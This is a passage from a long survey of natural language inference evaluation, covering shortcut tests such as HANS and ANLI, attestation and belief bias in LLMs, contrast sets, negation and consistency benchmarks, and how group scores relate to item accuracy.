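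HANS mostly tests changes that alter meaning, such as replacing "because" with "unless". But its sentences look very different from MNLI's, so a low score can partly reflect unfamiliar text. The distraction and noise tests cover only a few of the changes that should not affect the answer. ANLI's writers tried to fool only BERT and RoBERTa, so for later models its items are just difficult, unfamiliar text.

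### Whether consistency comes with accuracy

If models become stable as a by-product of mastering a task, researchers may not need to look for shortcuts one at a time. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make the best case that stability arises this way. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to graduate-level science questions. Each item appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four solved examples, two settings for the randomness of the output, and three noise conditions (no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or random strings at both ends). An item counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times.

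Across combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that brittleness mostly shows that a task is still hard for the model, and that earlier studies missed this because they focused on hard tasks. Performance and robustness were also correlated, at 0.91, on a separate benchmark of questions about tables.

An accurate model will often agree with itself by chance, since it rarely gives a wrong answer. To allow for this, the group calculated how consistent a model would be if it had the same probability *p* of being right in each configuration, independently of the others:

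- chance consistency = *p*²⁴

This gives 48% when *p* is 0.97 but 0.5% when *p* is 0.80. On the film reviews, where every model was 95–97% accurate, the baseline was 33–54%, and the models were consistent on 81–94% of the reviews.

But the baseline is too easy to beat, because it treats a model's 24 answers to one question as independent, when some questions are harder than others. A model that always answered 97 of 100 questions correctly and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the other three would be 100% consistent. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that mistakes cluster on particular items, as they do for almost any test taker. High accuracy also guarantees some consistency, which explains part of the correlation. If a model is 99% accurate in each of the 24 configurations, at most 24% of the items can have an error in one or more configurations, so it must be consistent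 on at least 76%.

The trend also has exceptions. Two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss both scored about 94% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but the larger gave the same answer every time on 78% of the questions and the smaller on only 56%. A model can also be stable because it keeps failing. On one set in the table benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models (63%) but an accuracy of only 4%.

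The evidence for NLI is indirect because none of the six datasets is an NLI set, although BoolQ is similar. The study also excluded closed models because of cost. All the changes preserve meaning, and most alter the prompt around an item rather than the item itself. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or to changes that alter meaning.

A model using a shortcut could easily pass this test, because the rule "not means contradiction" gives the same answer whether spaces or tabs separate the words. RoBERTa scores about 90% on MNLI, yet Rajaee's group found that it got most of the fully overlapping, non-entailed pairs in SNLI wrong. A defender of the mastery view could fairly reply that RoBERTa had mastered MNLI but not inference. If so, a high benchmark score can't by itself show that a model has the kind of mastery that brings robustness.

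### A shortcut that comes from pretraining

HANS and the hard part of SNLI target cues in labelled NLI data. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that LLMs can also bring shortcuts from their pretraining text. One is what they call attestation bias, where a model affirms a hypothesis because its training text supports it, regardless of the premise.

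"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs of short statements about the same two things. In one pair, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". To check whether a model was using the premise, the study replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, such as "resided in", and kept the hypothesis. It also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. With a random premise, the models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly for hypotheses they had labelled true as for other hypotheses. About 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so not every "entailment" answer was a mistake.

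Names seem to trigger the memory. The researchers replaced the original names with those of random well-known things of the same type, so that India exporting rice might become Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples. The inference from "exports tons of" to "exports" stayed the same, but the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%.

The group then divided the original items by whether the correct label agreed with the bias. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", a fact the models have memorized, so relying on memorization gives the right label. If the two sentences are reversed, the hypothesis is still a memorized fact, but memorization gives the wrong label because owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. The table uses a measure on which random answers score 0 and perfect answers score 100. In the last two columns, placeholders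 such as "location X" replace the names.

| Model | Memory agrees with label | Memory conflicts | Agrees, names hidden | Conflicts, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Hiding the names reduced the gap for all three models but made them rely more on a different shortcut. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones ("sprint" is rarer than "run"), so when the premise has rarer words than the hypothesis, the label is often entailment. The average drop in score on items where this frequency cue misleads grew from 10 to 16 points once the models could no longer use names.

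The size of attestation bias depends on the test. On an older contest set with more varied sentences, PaLM lost only 3.7 points when memory conflicted with the label, while GPT-3.5 lost 37. A high HANS score would not be evidence about the bias in either model, because there is no fact to remember about whether "the lawyer" advised "the actor".

Later work has tried to exploit the bias or train it away. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, have an LLM rewrite a premise as several statements it believes, then combine its answers to them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, retrained four models on invented pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London", where remembered facts don't help. The next table gives the bias on random-premise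 items, measured as the rate of "entailment" answers for hypotheses the model believes minus the rate for other hypotheses, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Worked reasoning in the prompt | Retrained on invented pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

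Worked reasoning reduced the bias in all four models but did not eliminate it in any of them, and it helped the largest model least. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published results of the random-premise test for current frontier models, so it is unknown whether they still have the bias.

### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

There is more evidence about recent models on a related weakness, belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) uses a broader term, the content effect, for the extent to which content helps reasoning when it supports the correct inference and harms it when it conflicts. Most tests use syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All mammals walk; whales are mammals;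 therefore whales walk" is valid but has a false conclusion, while "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as accuracy on items where logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict.

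| Model | Agree | Conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

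Twelve of the 14 models had a positive difference, and the average was 10.8 points. But much of the apparent bias in the weaker models has nothing to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that the "agree" group contains 64 invalid and 18 valid syllogisms, while the "conflict" group contains 20 invalid and 58 valid ones. A model that rejected every syllogism would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and the 52-point difference would count as "belief bias". Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid syllogisms and almost none of the invalid ones. A model that accepted syllogisms at those rates regardless of plausibility would have a difference of about 30 points, and Qwen3-Next Thinking's was 28. Gemma's difference is negative because it accepted too many syllogisms.

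This problem doesn't affect the four best models, because they got nearly everything right in both groups. They also gave matching answers to all four variants of a syllogism at least 95% of the time. Across the 14 models, accuracy and this kind of consistency correlated at 0.88. This supports Ashury-Tahan's group with evidence from a task much closer to NLI, including some closed models and changes to the items themselves.

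In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms with implausible conclusions and asked models whether each conclusion followed from the premises. They also used more than 300 belief-conflicting items from an earlier benchmark, NeuBAROCO.

| Model | BIS | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | – |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7% | 91.9% |
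| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 61.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues credit training for reasoning with helping models avoid the bias. The two GPT-5-nano rows support this, since the model gained almost 30 points when allowed to reason more. But Qwen3-32B did just as well on BIS with its thinking mode off, so a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to avoid the bias.

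GPT-4o's failures depended heavily on how the request was worded. The group retested GPT-4o on 100 items that the model had got wrong. It answered 5 correctly with the original prompt and 3 with a casual one. It answered 87 correctly when asked to reason step by step, which might be expected, but also 65 when merely asked politely. Politeness doesn't change the logic of a syllogism, so GPT-4o's answers were sensitive to rewording as well as biased.

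### What is left of the sceptical case

Belief bias used to be a good example for sceptics who argue that avoiding known shortcuts shows very little about robustness, because researchers keep finding new ones. It is now a poor example for the strongest models, at least on short syllogisms. The BIS scores alone wouldn't establish this, because a model that accepts every argument gets 100%. But Poddar's group tested both valid and invalid arguments, and four models still scored above 97% where plausibility conflicted with validity. Unless their developers trained them specifically on syllogisms, which outsiders can't check, general progress in reasoning removed this bias.

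The sceptic can still say that syllogisms are an unusually tidy corner of inference. There are only so many ways to combine "all", "some" and "no", and a program can check each of them. A 2026 contest, SemEval Task 11, shows how far that goes. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers penalised accuracy for any content effect:

- combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

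The penalty reduced the score of an entry with 99.48% accuracy and a content effect of 1.06 to 57.68. Even so, the leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) shows perfect scores with no content effect in both first and ninth place. The ninth-placed system combines an LLM with a fixed parsing procedure. Once a parser has reduced an argument to its form, plausibility can't influence the verdict, but the same procedure would not help with the example about Greg and the information he felt comfortable sharing.

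Results elsewhere are more mixed. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, and reports a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Thinking mode brought Qwen3-32B's bias close to zero on one of the two reasoning types. Prompting models to reason step by step is less effective. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to do this and to ignore plausibility often still argued for the believable answer.

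A model can also overcorrect. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the ordinary reading is correct. Nine LLMs averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people did better on the altered ones. Most of the models' mistakes came from answering as if there were a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 91% of the altered riddles right, and the researchers ran every model without its thinking mode, so the results are not evidence about how reasoning models perform with that mode on. They do show why a test of tricky items should also include straightforward ones.

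### Old failures and new passes

Many of the failures reported in this literature come from models that few people still use. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers mislead readers when they cite such failures as limits of present technology. Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, cites a 2017 study that added distracting text to reading-comprehension passages. The best system in that study scored 39 on the altered passages. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but later papers still cited the study as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa reached 96%.

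Bowman's objection to adversarially collected sets such as ANLI is that if a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%. Because many NLI labels are matters of judgement, someone could do the same to a careful human reader. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". That is right for the target model and its close relatives, but too strong for high scores by later models of a different design. A low score may still exaggerate such a model's weakness, but a score near the label ceiling would mean that it had answered many difficult items correctly, however they were chosen.

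Underclaiming does practical harm. A company whose system works well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and it may ignore their accurate warnings about discrimination. Governments and researchers also prepare less for capable systems if the literature keeps describing weak ones. Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. By that rule, attestation bias should be reported as a weakness of the three LLMs that McKenna's group tested in 2023 and the four open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, that Cheng's group tested in 2025, on a test built around a suspected bias, rather than as a weakness of LLMs in general.

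Bowman agrees that hype is a real problem but deliberately offers no matching rule for successes. Bowman's reason is that developers usually check that a new model can still do what the last one did, but nobody routinely checks whether an old failure persists. That reason is now much weaker for NLI, because developers have largely stopped publishing results on these tests. Success on one test also generalizes no further than failure does. GPT-4o got 94.0% of the belief-conflicting items in NeuBAROCO right, apparently setting plausibility aside, but it got one item in five wrong on BIS, which tests the same bias with the same kind of argument.

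## Replacement tests that score related items together

An ordinary accuracy score counts every item separately, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" earns a point each time that happens to be right. To remove this advantage, researchers write small groups of near-identical items with different labels and credit the model only if it gets the whole group right. A cue that gives the right answer on one item then gives a wrong answer on another. The new premise for the girl and her ox followed the same principle, although its creators scored each edit separately.

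### Edits that change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to revise SNLI pairs. For each of the two other labels, a worker changed one sentence as little as possible to make that label correct. One premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. The revised hypotheses are "The man wears glasses", which is entailed, and "The man wears bifocals", which is neutral. Other workers revised the premise instead. Three further workers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each kind of edit has its own test set of 800 pairs, built from 400 originals.

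The premise edits are designed to defeat hypothesis cues. They leave the hypothesis unchanged but give it the two labels it didn't have originally. A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer for all three versions, so it gets exactly one right, and that one is an edit only when it gets the original wrong. A classifier that scores 69% on ordinary SNLI should therefore score (100 − 69)/2, or 15.5%, on the edited premises. Kaushik's group measured 15.4%.

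The LLM scores below come from *DecodingTrust* (2023), which used the same two sets without solved examples in the prompt.

| System | Ordinary SNLI | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |
| BERT trained on SNLI | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 90% | 90% |

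BERT evidently used the premise, or it would have scored far below 54%, but its score still fell 36 points when a small change to the premise changed the label. GPT-4 did equally well on both sets, so misleading hypothesis cues don't seem to have affected it much. These scores count each item separately, so BERT got at most 54% of the premise groups right, and possibly far fewer.

Kaushik and colleagues also used the edits as training data. Trained on 8,300 pairs that included edits, BERT scored 64.6% on the edited premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, but its score on ordinary SNLI fell by about four points. The benefit may not extend much beyond the edits themselves. A follow-up reported the finding stated in its title, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020).

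### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, preferably the dataset's creators, write a few close variants of each test item they selected, most of them with a different label. The experts did this without consulting a model, so that the variants wouldn't target one model's quirks. The main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of groups, each consisting of an original item and its variants, in which the model answers every item correctly.

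None of their ten datasets was an NLI set. She, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *ScoNe*, built an NLI set with 1,202 groups of six examples. Within a group, the premise and hypothesis always differ by the same noun substitution, and only the negations vary. In the group below, the hypothesis repeats the premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse". Someone who fell off a horse may or may not have fallen off a racehorse, so the label is neutral. But someone who did not fall off a horse did not fall off a racehorse either, so negating the fall changes the label to entailment. A negation elsewhere in the sentence does not affect the label, and two negations of the fall cancel out.

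| Premise | Correct label | Rule 1: ignore negation | Rule 2: reverse if there is exactly one negation | DeBERTa | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse. | neutral | right | right | 82% | 99% |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | neutral | right | wrong | 86% | 97% |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | neutral | right | right | 82% | 98% |
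| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | neutral | right | right | 91% | 89% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | entailment | wrong | right | 5% | 69% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | entailment | wrong | wrong | 5% | 43% |
| Average over items | | 67% | 67% | 58% | 82% |
| Whole groups | | 0% | 0% | at most 5% | at most 43% |

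The DeBERTa model here is an encoder trained on MNLI, ANLI and FEVER, and its scores nearly match those of a system that ignores negation. InstructGPT, an early LLM trained to follow instructions, scored 82% with the best prompt, but its group accuracy was at most 43%, because a model can't get whole groups right more often than it gets their hardest item right.

The errors were partly due to the test format. When She et al. had InstructGPT finish short stories containing the same kind of negation, 92% of its endings made sense without examples in the prompt and 95% did with them.

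### How much of the drop is arithmetic

A model's group score is nearly always lower than its item score, even if the model has no particular weakness. As with Ashury-Tahan's 24 configurations, a model that gets each item right with probability *p*, independently of the others, should get all *k* items in a group right with probability *p*^*k*. At 95% per item, groups of four give 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. Without independence, the score can range from 80%, when no two errors share a group and 20% of the groups contain one, to 95%, when the errors fill 5% of the groups. Scattered mistakes would produce a fall from 95% to 81.5%, so the fall is not evidence of brittleness.

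| Accuracy per item | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 53.1% |
| 80% | 64.0% | 41.0% | 26.2% |

When some items in a group are harder than others, the right baseline for the group score is the product of the items' separate accuracies. A score above the product means that errors cluster, perhaps because some groups are difficult or have wrong labels. A score below it reflects worse on the model. For example, a model that gives the same answer to two items with opposite labels scores 50% per item, which makes the product 25%, but it never gets a pair right.

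Five of the 2020 contrast sets have exactly one edit per original, which makes them easy to check. The table shows three of them. On the other two, both question-answering sets, the group score is two to three points above the product. The product is approximate because the original scores may cover more items than the experts edited.

| Task and model | Groups | Original items | Edited items | Product | Measured group accuracy |
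|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | 488 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| Whether an argument supports a claim, RoBERTa | 217 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Which word a phrase attaches to, a grammatical parser | 150 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

For the first two tasks, the group score adds no information beyond the separate scores, and reflects only that the edited items were harder for the models. The edits were not harder for people. In a check on film reviews, the researchers scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edits. The parser's group score, however, is well below the product. In one example, the parser had to attach the phrase after "demanded talks" to either "demanded" or "talks". The phrase "with local US commanders" belongs with "talks", while "with great urgency" belongs with "demanded". Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser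 had a fixed bias toward one of the two words and almost never changed its attachment when the phrase changed.

### Answers that must obey a rule

Tests of logical consistency compare a model's answers with one another, so they don't need correct labels. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) set out two requirements for NLI. Contradiction should be symmetric, so that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Labels should also be transitive, so that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

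Even symmetry is hard to satisfy in practice. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), a study of mathematical sentences, found that LLMs violated it on 49 contradictions, about a tenth of those checked. The people who labelled an older NLI dataset did worse. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) tested transitivity by combining ordinary inferences with verbs that introduce a clause, such as "know", and found that the NLI models of the time did not handle the combinations reliably.

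In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) built such chains automatically, using a four-step procedure that replaces words with their antonyms.

1. A program picks a noun, verb, adjective or adverb in a hypothesis and replaces it with an antonym from the dictionary WordNet. Two filters remove ungrammatical and nonsensical results.
2. The model under test labels the original hypothesis against the modified one, in both directions. The pair stays in the test only if the model answers "entailment" both times or "contradiction" both times.
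3. The model labels the premise against each version of the hypothesis.
4. The program checks whether the answers obey the four rules in the table below.

Because every label comes from the model, nobody has to annotate the new sentences. The four models were BART-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-large and ModernBERT-base, all fine-tuned for NLI. Wu and Last didn't test any LLMs for consistency; they only tried some as a source of antonyms, and found them no better than WordNet and more expensive. The table shows how often the models broke each rule, from the best model to the worst, with their ordinary accuracy in the last row. WANLI is a dataset that a machine drafted and people revised.

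| Premise to hypothesis | Hypothesis to modified hypothesis | Premise to modified hypothesis must be | MNLI | SNLI | WANLI | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment | 6–10% | 5–19% | 7–12% | 9–26% |
| entailment | contradiction | contradiction | 26–35% | 15–29% | 12–17% | 35–52% |
| neutral | entailment | anything but contradiction | 2–5% | 1–6% | 7–12% | 1–18% |
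| neutral | contradiction | anything but entailment | 1–2% | 1–3% | 2–3% | 3–5% |
| Accuracy on the original pairs | | | 88–91% | 86–88% | 62–67% | 21–41% |

The models broke the second rule most often. In one case, the premise was that an industry might be regulated in the future if it failed to police itself. The model labeled "Regulation is a possibility for the future" as entailed by the premise and as contradicting "Regulation is a possibility for the past", but it also labeled the second sentence as entailed by the premise.

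Much of the 26–35% on MNLI may again come from ordinary mistakes adding up across a chain. A chain requires three judgments (the reverse check adds a fourth). If each of the three is independently right 90% of the time, all three are right in 73% of chains, so ordinary mistakes could break a rule in up to 27%. The rates for the first two rounds of ANLI are even weaker evidence, because each round supplied only about 155 modified sentences. BART's 50% on one rule in round 2, for instance, must come from a handful of chains.

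Some violations also come from bad antonyms. One model labeled as true the claim that Japan became "the local supplier for Korea", labeled the version with "the national supplier" as contradicting it, and then labeled that version as true too. The contradiction label was wrong, since a supplier can be both local and national.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. The models were right on about nine in ten MNLI items and only about two thirds of WANLI items, but they broke the second rule about half as often on WANLI. A model that answers "neutral" to everything would never enter a chain, and one that answers "entailment" to everything would obey every rule.

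A sensible reader can also break rules such as transitivity, because NLI uses an everyday standard of inference. "Tweety is a penguin" entails "Tweety is a bird". By the everyday standard, "Tweety is a bird" entails "Tweety flies", because a reader who knows only that Tweety is a bird would infer that Tweety most likely flies. But "Tweety is a penguin" contradicts "Tweety flies". A model that faithfully follows ordinary NLI labels will therefore sometimes violate transitivity, even though transitivity holds in strict logic.

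The closest evidence for LLMs comes from *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025), which splits the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test items into single facts. In one item, the premise has a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Its facts include that there are two people, that they are men, and that they cut the grass by hand. A model should label the hypothesis as entailed only if it labels every fact as entailed, and as contradicted only if it labels at least one fact as contradicted.

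| Model | Agrees with SNLI's label | Consistent | Consistent when it disagrees with SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 46.9% |

GPT-4o's answers were consistent with one another on three quarters of the items where it disagreed with SNLI. It may have misread those items in a stable way, or it may have read them correctly and the SNLI label was wrong. Consistency doesn't show which. The rule for contradictions is also not strictly valid. If exactly one of two dogs is running, "both dogs are running" is false, but either "the black dog is running" or "the white dog is running" could be true.

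### Cues and costs in the edits

An editor who changes a label has habits too. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model a writer who starts from unbiased examples but rejects some of those in which a certain word appears with an unexpected label. With two labels and a rejection rate of *r*, the share of the word's appearances that have the favoured label becomes:

- share = 1/(2 − *r*)

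A rejection rate of 20% raises the share from 50% to 56%. Over 100 appearances, that difference can't be distinguished from chance, but over 10,000 it is 11 standard errors from one half. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the cue easier for a model to learn rather than diluting it. In SNLI, the test picked out ordinary words such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment), as well as the familiar "sleeping" and "nobody".

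The hypothesis edits by Kaushik's workers have the same problem. A classifier that had learned SNLI's hypothesis cues scored 53.2% on the edited hypotheses without seeing the premises, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most frequent label. The workers evidently used many of the same words as SNLI's original writers. Editing the premise instead avoids this, but it can leave new cues there. For example, "alone" was one of the words workers most often inserted to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction.

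When a program edits the test items, a model can learn the editing rule as a cue to the label. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a grammar of English to change the tense of MNLI sentences. "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano" are compatible, so the program changes the label to neutral. RoBERTa scored 93.2% on the original pairs and 5.4% on the edited ones. After training on such edits, it scored 99.1%.

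Both of the last two figures are misleading. Three experts checked a sample of the program's output and agreed with only 76% of the labels it had changed. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", even though the tenses differ. The sample was small and also covered other kinds of edit, but a model that scores 99% on labels this unreliable has most likely learned to treat mismatched tenses as "neutral".

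Expert editing avoids the worst of this but produces small tests. Most edits took the experts one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours. Edits for the parser took 15 minutes each. One of the ten sets, made from yes/no questions about passages, has only 70 groups, so RoBERTa's group accuracy of 59% on it is uncertain by nearly 12 points either way.

LLMs can write edits far more cheaply than people can, but a model's score then depends on which LLM wrote them. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), accuracy on edited SNLI items was 57% when GPT-3.5 wrote the edits and 81% when GPT-4o did, compared with 86% on the originals.

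### How close these tests are to their ceilings

ScoNe is saturated for encoders trained on it. She et al. got 100% on all six kinds of item after training DeBERTa on ScoNe's own training groups, even though the test groups swap different nouns. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found that encoders trained this way scored above 99% on several parts of the test, too high to compare them. When they trained encoders on SNLI instead, the scores fell to 62.8% for BERT-large and 64.4% for RoBERTa-large, slightly below the 67% that comes from ignoring negation. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 53.4% without fine-tuning or examples. Neither study tested a frontier LLM.

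GPT-4 scored 90% on Kaushik's edited pairs in 2023, which leaves little room for improvement, and wrong or disputed labels could account for some of the remaining 10%. Stronger models may well have since reached the highest score possible with these labels.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports the newest group scores, from models run in April 2026. Its items are questions rather than premise–hypothesis pairs, but the possible answers ("yes", "no" and "cannot be determined") correspond to the NLI labels. Each of the 350 families has a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, states that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version rewrites the rule as "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Other versions add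 one or two negations to the question.

| Model | Base questions | Whole families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen emphasise GPT-5.4-mini's gap of almost 39 points. If the reformulations had been as easy for the model as the base questions, and its errors independent, it would have answered every question correctly in 95% of families. Requiring a whole family to be correct therefore explains only about four points of the gap. The rest comes from particular reformulations. The model got both the base question and its contrapositive right in only 72.4% of families, compared with 98.7% for the base question and its passive version.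 Its accuracy across all 1,750 questions was about 91%, and independent errors at that rate would leave 61–64% of families fully correct, which is very close to the measured figure. The model is bad at contrapositives and double negation, but its errors are no more scattered or contradictory than that weakness implies.

High reasoning effort left GPT-5.4's total score unchanged, but it raised the score on families with nested negation from 50% to 94% and lowered it on families about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. On the "all" and "some" families, the model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times. Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong and attribute them to excessive caution. However, a strict logician might give some of the same answers if the questions involve inferring "some" from "all", because in modern logic "all unicorns are white" is true when there are no unicorns.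 Gu and Chen checked the labels themselves but did not measure how other people answer.

With those 50 families left out, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 97.7% of families right. The best models of early 2026 score close to the maximum on the remaining kinds of question, and still score clearly higher than GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning.

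## Replacement tests with harder or newly written items

Scoring related items together makes a test stricter without making any single item harder. Researchers have also tried to make the items themselves harder by lengthening the premises, using specialist text, putting several misleading cues into one pair, and using one model to write items that another gets wrong. All of these can lower scores, but a score can fall because the inference is harder, the text is longer, readers need specialist knowledge, or more of the labels are wrong. Many wrong labels can keep scores low enough to make an unreliable test look unsaturated.

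Very hard items are also of limited use. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports results for 38 models on graduate economics problems. Accuracy on individual problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%, and the best model got 83% right overall. Problems that every model solves, or that none does, do little to distinguish models, so a replacement test needs items of varied difficulty.

### Long passages from exams

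In *Natural Language Inference in Context*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) took their items from exams instead of paying crowdworkers to write them. Aptitude tests for police recruits, medical students and job applicants often give a passage and a statement, and the candidate answers "true", "false" or "cannot say", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. The resulting dataset, ConTRoL, has 8,325 pairs, 804 of them in the test set. The premises average 452 words, and about half of the pairs have a premise of several paragraphs.

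In one item, five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news magazines first appear on television in September. By January only seven of the ten new shows are still on the air, including all five sitcoms. At least one drama must be among the three cancelled shows, because there were only two news magazines. Reaching this conclusion takes several steps of reasoning, and no single sentence in the premise resembles the hypothesis.

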